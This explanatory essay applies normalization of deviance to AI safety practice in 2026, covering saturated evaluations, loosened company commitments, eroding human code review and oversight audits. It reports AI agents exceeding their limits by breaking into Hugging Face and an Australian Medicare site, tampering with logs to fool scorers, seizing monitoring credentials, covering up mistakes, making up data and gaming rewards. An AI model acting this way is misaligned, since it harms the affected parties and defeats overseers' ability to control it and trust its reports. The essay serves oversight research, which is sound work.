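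One proposed test looks at when companies change their safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive. This is a better test than checking only whether policies have changed, and researchers can apply it using the published versions of the policies.

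### Trust in what agents produce

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on AI output, both by people who use AI and by those who build it. He argues that models do not follow instructions consistently, yet people let AI agents, which can run code or send email on their own, take consequential actions. People then stop checking these actions because they usually go well.

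An attacker can make this much worse through prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post recommending Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about such attacks until one caused economic harm that made headlines.

The arithmetic of the Shuttle's safe landings also applies here. Suppose an office manager reviews an agent's first 1,000 actions, finds nothing wrong and stops reviewing. That record cannot rule out a harmful action rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day could do harm 30 times a day. If nobody tried to interfere with the agent during the first 1,000 actions, the record also provides no evidence of what will happen when an attacker does.

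Rehberger's claim is the closest of the AI claims to the footbridge case, because in it human review disappears while the agent keeps its permission to act. It is also the easiest to test, since a company could track whether the share of agents' actions that a person reviews falls over time.

### Tests that the models have outgrown

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, a report on how they tested it and what they found. Much of the testing is meant to rule out dangerous abilities. For example, to check whether a model could do a junior researcher's job unaided, testers might give it twenty small research problems. A model that fails most of them almost certainly could not do the job, but one that solves all twenty might only be good at small problems. Once every strong model passes, the test is saturated, and its results can no longer be used to tell safe models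 from dangerous ones.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to conclude that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would fail the small problems one time in fifty, and a model without it would fail nine times in ten. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 0.25 percent. Now suppose the test is saturated and the company asks its staff instead. They would miss the ability half the time if the model had it, and would correctly report its absence 95 percent of the time if it did not. If they report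 that the model lacks the ability, the chance drops only to about 5.5 percent. The company can write "threshold not crossed" in both cases, although the remaining risk is about 22 times as high in the second.

Asking more employees would help only if they were likely to make different mistakes. Colleagues who use the same model for the same kind of work probably share blind spots. Their opinions also count as internal evidence on the auditors' scale, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

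Asking staff is defensible because those who use a model all day may notice abilities that no test measures. NASA suffered from a rule that kept engineers' hunches out of its launch reviews. Anthropic also told its readers that the tests had stopped working, whereas the bridge inspector's letter never changed. The evidence became weaker, but anyone who reads successive system cards can see that the basis of the verdict has shifted.

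Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If three models in a row scored "at least 16 hours," an official would not know whether the third was slightly or vastly more capable than the first.

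The companies' tests saturated because the models improved faster than people could write harder tests, which is not in itself a sign of laxity. A company's response is more revealing, since it can either delay a release until it has a test that works or go ahead with whatever evidence remains. Each time it goes ahead, it sets a precedent for doing so again, and NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion began with such precedents.

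Companies also publish worrying safety results. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic's safety report on its latest model had found "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse," including support for chemical weapon development. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had updated Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave and absolutely forbids helping to make such weapons. This resembles the Space Shuttle's external tank, whose specification allowed no foam loss while foam kept coming off. Nobody knows how to train a model that never breaks a rule, so some departures were predictable. The useful safeguard would be a stated failure rate that the company will not exceed.

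### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, is the clearest case of a loosened standard. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

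By Barkett and his co-authors' test, this counts toward normalization because the new condition is about competitors. It would also fail the test for justified relaxations, because a company can't learn whether its own safeguards work from the fact that its rivals are close behind.

The change is harder to condemn on its merits. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the others. Someone could sincerely accept this argument while believing that the danger is as great as ever. But the argument has no natural limit, because in a close race no company has a significant lead and all of them can use the same reasoning at once.

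NASA managers came to believe that foam was mainly a maintenance problem, whereas Anthropic continued to warn about the danger after it weakened its promise. It rewrote the promise openly because it considered keeping it alone too great a sacrifice. This was a deliberate trade-off rather than normalization of deviance, so a safety office that corrected everyone's beliefs about the risk would not reverse it.

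### Pauses, a canceled release and new promises

Later in 2026, OpenAI took steps that a company sliding into complacency would be unlikely to take. After a series of incidents with its agents, it paused training of its most advanced models, spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois confirmed in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). On 28 September, it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, head of safety systems Saachi Jain reportedly said that the model had been more deceptive and had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

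The cancellation is the best evidence against the normalization thesis. OpenAI got a bad test result and held back the product. When NASA had a comparable result from a nozzle joint in June 1985, it flew again a month later. The comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, because the company had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day. Stopping is easier with a substitute ready, as NASA found with Starliner.

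The training pause was narrower than it sounded. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a skeptical commentary, points out that OpenAI kept all its commercial products running and diverted 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety monitoring. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot and take ourselves far off the frontier." His remark suggests that competition limited how long OpenAI would pause. The pause was still a real concession, since the company gave up training time that it presumably wanted.

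OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised new kinds of evidence. In September, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI also proposed that month that companies prepare safety cases before training a model. That would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, the reverse of what happened with the foam.

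Whether these promises improve the evidence will depend on the details. The evaluators that Barkett and his co-authors recommend would not need a developer's cooperation or money and could publish their own findings. An evaluator inside the company depends on its cooperation, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the Shuttle program for data. A safety case does not guarantee safety, as the loss of the Nimrod showed, and one written before training has to describe a model that does not exist yet. Most of its evidence must come from earlier models, so it will be only as good as the argument that the next model will resemble them.

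The main changes can be sorted by the proposed test:

| Change in 2026 | Direction | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic relies on a staff survey, February | Weaker evidence | A model that outgrew the tests |
| Anthropic makes its pause conditional, February | Looser standard | Competition |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Stricter | Incidents with its agents |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Stricter | Poor results in alignment tests |
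| Both companies promise embedded evaluators, September | Stricter, if they do it | Incidents and public alarm |

Only the second row clearly matches the prediction for normalization. But the list is short and contains only changes that made news, and companies have much more reason to announce stricter measures than looser ones.

The test also assumes that competition lowers standards, which is not always true. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. A company might therefore tighten its rules for commercial reasons, which would look like learning. Anyone applying the test would have to check whether the stricter rules lasted after public attention faded.

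### Robinson's essay and the replies

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the document for judging whether a model is too risky to release, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning, he published the essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

A safety employee who quit OpenAI criticized iterative deployment, the company's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never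 met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making airplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down, according to extracts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson told NPR that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents now need much more rigor and redundancy than systems did "even a few months ago." He did not claim that OpenAI had become less careful over time. This would be like a council that still orders the full ultrasound test of a footbridge every spring but has started letting trucks cross. The council still checks every weld against the same crack limit, but the old inspection is no longer enough because the bridge now carries a much heavier load.

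If he is right, an outsider comparing this year's system card with last year's could miss the problem, because the new one might be at least as thorough. The outsider would need to compare the thoroughness of the tests with the harm the model could do.

Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay but objected that the need was not new, since a company should prepare for the systems it is about to build. Joshua Achiam, who had recently left OpenAI, where he had led the Mission Alignment team, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct." He wrote that safety practices that had worked a year earlier were not enough to prevent serious incidents with the newest models.

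Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to popularize iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that it had been "a massive success," because if the technology has turned out too dangerous to scale much further, releasing it was how people learned this. Brundage answered that companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but that releasing a system with flaws they already know about only speeds up releases.

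Roon has a point about chatbots, whose early failures were mostly survivable and taught people things that tests had not. Brundage's distinction is more useful for deciding when to stop. When NASA launched another tank after the foam loss on STS-112, it already knew that the ramp could break off, and flying again was not a way to find out why. A company that releases a system with a known flaw can likewise be asked what it expects to learn that it could not learn in a laboratory.

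OpenAI's official reply was that it makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure," and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The canceled release supports the statement about holding models back. Only OpenAI can check the claim that no model becomes too capable to manage, and the summer's escapes are evidence against it.

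Robinson's testimony has the usual weaknesses of a resignation essay. He had decided to leave before he wrote it, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said that speaking out was his own decision. But his criticism is more credible because he was partly responsible for the reports and the framework that he now thinks inadequate.

### Precautions that companies never took

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the year's incidents differently. In an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish alignment, which changes the model so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which places external limits on what the model can do. They argue that either known control methods or existing norms for governing organizations would have prevented the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

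On this account, OpenAI had failed to adopt a precaution that security specialists already considered basic, rather than gradually losing one it once had. This is ordinary negligence in a young industry, and Vaughan's theory adds little to that explanation. The remedy is to adopt the missing precaution, whereas a company that has drifted needs a fixed baseline to compare itself with.

Both accounts can be true, but of different periods. A company might begin without adequate controls, get through several releases unharmed, and conclude that it doesn't need to add them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Companies may have skipped these precautions partly because nothing had gone wrong without them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control is not a solved problem, and that today's methods will fall behind unless companies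 invest in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort that misbehaving agents were discovered while still far from causing serious harm. This is good news if companies treat the incidents as failures, which NASA did not do when its O-rings eroded. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the strong public reaction will change how companies behave.

### Alarm inside the companies

Much of the alarm at AI companies in late 2026 comes from insiders, whereas Vaughan's theory predicts that insiders will be calm, as NASA's managers were about foam strikes on the shuttle.

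On 9 October, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and that Anthropic declined to comment. Axios returned to the subject on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Some of the debate was about whether to train new ones at all.

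OpenAI had meanwhile added an outspoken critic to its board. Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work and now heads the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview published on 16 November that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). One director cannot change a company's course alone, but nobody in Jesse Moore's chain of command would have put the engineers' objection to him so plainly.

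If these reports are accurate, the people closest to the models have not learned to see the danger as normal. They continue because they think stopping alone would be pointless, because they hope to fix the problems in time, or because others make the decision. But Thiokol's engineers were frightened too, and frightened employees do not necessarily have any influence over a launch. Only records of particular decisions would show whether the doubts reached the people who approved a release, how they responded, and whether they asked for less evidence than the year before.

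Outsiders have almost none of those records. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors and guardrails, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Most of the results were not public, and nobody knew of tangible harm. OpenAI had recently described six cases and said it would report more. Six cases chosen by the company cannot show whether such behavior is becoming more common, or whether investigators are closing cases on weaker explanations than before. Overseers are also not always told promptly. AI Central reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had opened non-public files on a government health portal.

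The departures are just as hard to interpret. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* lists the exits of OpenAI's head of ethics, of Achiam, and of Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team earlier in the year. It also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The names alone don't show whether these losses left OpenAI with fewer people able to object or were normal turnover.

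The evidence could become even scarcer if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models for internal use, as some of their employees are discussing in the November debate. Both companies publish system cards when they release models, so unreleased models may never get a public one, even though the companies' staff and agents would be using them every day.

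## When AI systems write the reports

At NASA and Wirecard, people did the work, wrote the reports and checked them. A company that relies on AI agents may have one agent write a piece of software, a second review it and a third summarize the result for the manager who approves it. That manager is in much the same position as Jesse Moore before the Challenger launch, except that there may be very few people at the levels below.

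### Twice as much to review

The best evidence comes from software, because companies record every change. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague traditionally reads it before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI, and the average developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

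The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the shares that He and colleagues report gives rough counts:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests (indexed to 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
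| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

Although the reviewers looked at more than twice as many changes as before, the number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold.

The usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 percent at the start to 85 percent by the end, and the share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One explanation is that the work was sound and the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. He and colleagues found some support for this. People wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

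The other explanation is that less thorough review hid the problems. A steady merge rate means little if the people or programs deciding what to merge have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, but a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault, so the revert rate could stay flat while faults increased. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

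This is close to the footbridge case. In 2024 a colleague had probably read a merged change, but by 2026 it might have been examined only by another program. The assurance weakened only if the AI reviewers were worse than the people they replaced, which the study did not measure. The company also chose some of this openly when it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

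A similar change is under way in open-source AI projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that by June 2026 people were writing 36 percent as many review comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over more lines, and a short comment can come from a careful reader.

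Some of the unread code may not need reading. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some changes without review did so for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. This suggests that people save their attention for riskier changes, which is sensible as long as they can recognize a risky change before they read it.

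AI reviewers do not necessarily reduce the human workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that software maintainers had about 14 percent more comments per pull request and 10 percent more pull requests to go through after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

### The right answer by the wrong method

More reviewers would not solve the whole problem. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), describe their fieldwork in a laboratory where biologists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed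 margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

Checking the method takes much longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

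The amount of reading grows quickly as the number of agents increases. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages. If those messages were as long as the ones about presidents, one person would need about ten working weeks to read them once.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person in charge of an agent can oversee it effectively only if they know what it can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Being able to pause an agent doesn't help someone who cannot tell when to pause it. They add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

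### Ratings by the company's own models

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings. Bodkin and colleagues report that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that a person can do this without understanding the work.

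The index is useful because the company can publish it repeatedly, but its accuracy depends on the rater. Suppose the true share is 15 percent, and the rater correctly counts every task that Claude led but also wrongly counts one in eight of the others. The index would be about 26 percent (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.125 = 0.256). A rater that instead missed some of the tasks Claude led would make the share look too low.

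A constant error would matter less, because the index could still show a trend. The greater danger is that a company replaces the rating model with a newer one that judges differently. The index could then change even if what it measures had not. Anthropic could check for this by having each new rater, and some people, grade a fixed set of tasks from February. A company might want the number to err in either direction, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators.

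Outside evaluators rely on AI too. METR used one of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7, to score incidents of AI misbehavior, and almost half of the incidents came from Anthropic's system cards. An overseer is less independent when it uses a company's product to evaluate that company, though its scores may still be accurate.

### Whether the reporter is honest

Those scores appear in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users wanted. The scores measure how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deception). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

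The catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often agents mislead people, because METR selected the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mostly on what companies had published. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources, which may mean only that Anthropic discloses more than its rivals.

Before the Hugging Face incident, METR also found that no agent had taken effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as finding that OpenAI's agents ran "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions." According to the two organizations, the agents mainly aimed to fool the automated system that scored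 their test results.

The investigators could still work out what had happened. This supports the view in AI as Normal Technology that current agents are bad at hiding what they have done, although investigators can count only the attempts they discover. OpenAI has also said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

Less dramatic cases may matter more for everyday reports. Mother Jones notes that the six incidents OpenAI described in September included cases of models covering up mistakes and making up data. Anyone relying on such a model for a monthly report would be in the same position as Wirecard's auditors, who relied on the trustee's letters.

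### Fewer people who saw the work

Both Shuttle investigations depended on concerns that people had put in writing. The Rogers Commission had John Miller's memos and Roger Boisjoly's warning, and the Columbia investigators had the email that Rodney Rocha wrote but never sent. These documents showed who had understood a danger and when.

People who do not read the work are less likely to write such memos. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. Roon, the OpenAI employee who defended iterative deployment, wrote that his colleagues have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model read what another has produced. He thought people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These two remarks do not show what most researchers do.

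Complete transcripts can replace some of the missing testimony. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents' actions and written reasoning, far more detail than NASA's files held about any launch decision. But Passi and Singh warn that an agent's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. A transcript also does not show whether a person saw the problem and told a superior.

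At OpenAI, people still saw some of the warning signs themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed agents going online without permission about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts its staff had investigated and rightly dismissed, so it is hard to say how unreasonable the decision was.

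### Two breaches and who reported them

Hugging Face was the first to notice the July breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real warnings from routine noise, detected the intrusion. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

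A second breach had already happened in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent saw no patients' records. OpenAI found the breach only in a review that began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If Hugging Face had not raised the alarm, the Australian breach might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

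| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim or the public | 21 July | 10 September |

(The Medicare date is 19 June in Australian time. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but documents released to the Australian parliament support the June date.)

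Of the 84 days before OpenAI informed Australia, up to 55 passed before it recorded the breach and at least 29 passed afterward. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first period, by detecting the breach sooner. OpenAI attributed the later delay in reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

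Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed its notice to an address for tip-offs from the public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff did not see it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the government's senior cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email. An inquiry will also examine why Australia's own agencies had not detected the breach.

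In both cases, OpenAI could have learned from its own records what its agents had done. A search of billions of past agent runs uncovered the Medicare breach, so the evidence had been there for weeks before anyone looked for it.

### Checks that an AI system can learn to pass

An organization can watch for a slow decline with random samples, planted errors, fixed limits and written reasons for overruling objections. Nobody has tested these safeguards over several years on reports written by AI, so the case for or against each one rests mostly on argument.

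The main new difficulty is that an AI system can learn what its checkers reward. People do this too, but a model can learn it over a huge number of training attempts. Axios reports that during one of OpenAI's training runs, models sometimes received rewards after completing tasks in ways their developers had not intended. If developers use a check repeatedly in training, a model can therefore learn to pass it without doing the work properly.

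Random selection should hold up best, because a system that knows exactly how the sampling works still cannot predict which item an auditor will choose. But it could learn to make every item look acceptable, so the auditor also needs to examine the method. Bodkin and colleagues propose combining random selection with an oral examination. Auditors would choose a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice to explain its design and results without help from AI. If they failed, the company could not release anything that depended on the work until they had put this right.

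By the same arithmetic as for a run of safe flights, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail an audit. If 5 percent would fail, a company would need 90 audits for the same chance. If only one piece of work in 1,000 had a serious problem, 17 audits would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding such a problem. Random audits could therefore show that staff in general no longer understand their work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous exception.

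No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and his co-authors acknowledge that competition might lead companies to weaken them. But the audits have an advantage over checks on the AI system itself, because they test whether the people who approve its work understand it, and even an honest report does little good if nobody can judge it.

Planted errors would still measure how often reviewers, human or software, catch faults. An overseer would have to invent new faults each time and keep them out of the training data. Otherwise the test would gradually come to measure whether the reviewer recognizes planted errors.

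Written reasons would probably lose the most value. A manager who has to write down why he is overruling an engineer must spend some time on the objection. Thiokol's staff produced 17 reasons for the O-rings, and an AI system can produce that many plausible reasons in seconds. Requiring a testable prediction would still help.

Fixed limits and counts can work as well as before if the numbers come from records that the agents cannot change. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. Hugging Face's records were more useful as an independent check partly because OpenAI did not control them.

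Outside investigators also need the right to see the records. Passi and Singh argue that organizations should insist on access to logs and independent assessment before they adopt an AI system, so that they do not depend on the supplier's goodwill after an accident. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily with METR and Redwood Research. The first signs of trouble had appeared in May, but Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

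### What AI could make easier

AI could also remove some of the obstacles that made earlier oversight fail. Hugging Face used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company said would usually take days. Before every Shuttle launch, a similar system could have assembled the O-ring history, including the flights without O-ring damage that Thiokol's engineers left off their charts. Somebody would still have needed to ask for that history and act on it.

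AI could also make blind review more practical. People who have approved something before remember doing so, but an overseer can give a fresh copy of a model only this year's evidence and the original criterion. The copy might share the blind spots of the system that wrote the report, so a model from a different developer would be better.

Repeating other people's calculations is becoming much easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and try to reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. If an overseer could rerun every calculation in a contractor's report overnight, many claims that are now impractical to verify would become easy to check.

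But rerunning an analysis only confirms that the same procedure gives the same answer. If a reviewer had rerun the fruit fly analysis, the program would have used the same single fly and produced the same acceptable number. To find the mistake, somebody had to know that the analysis should have included the other flies.
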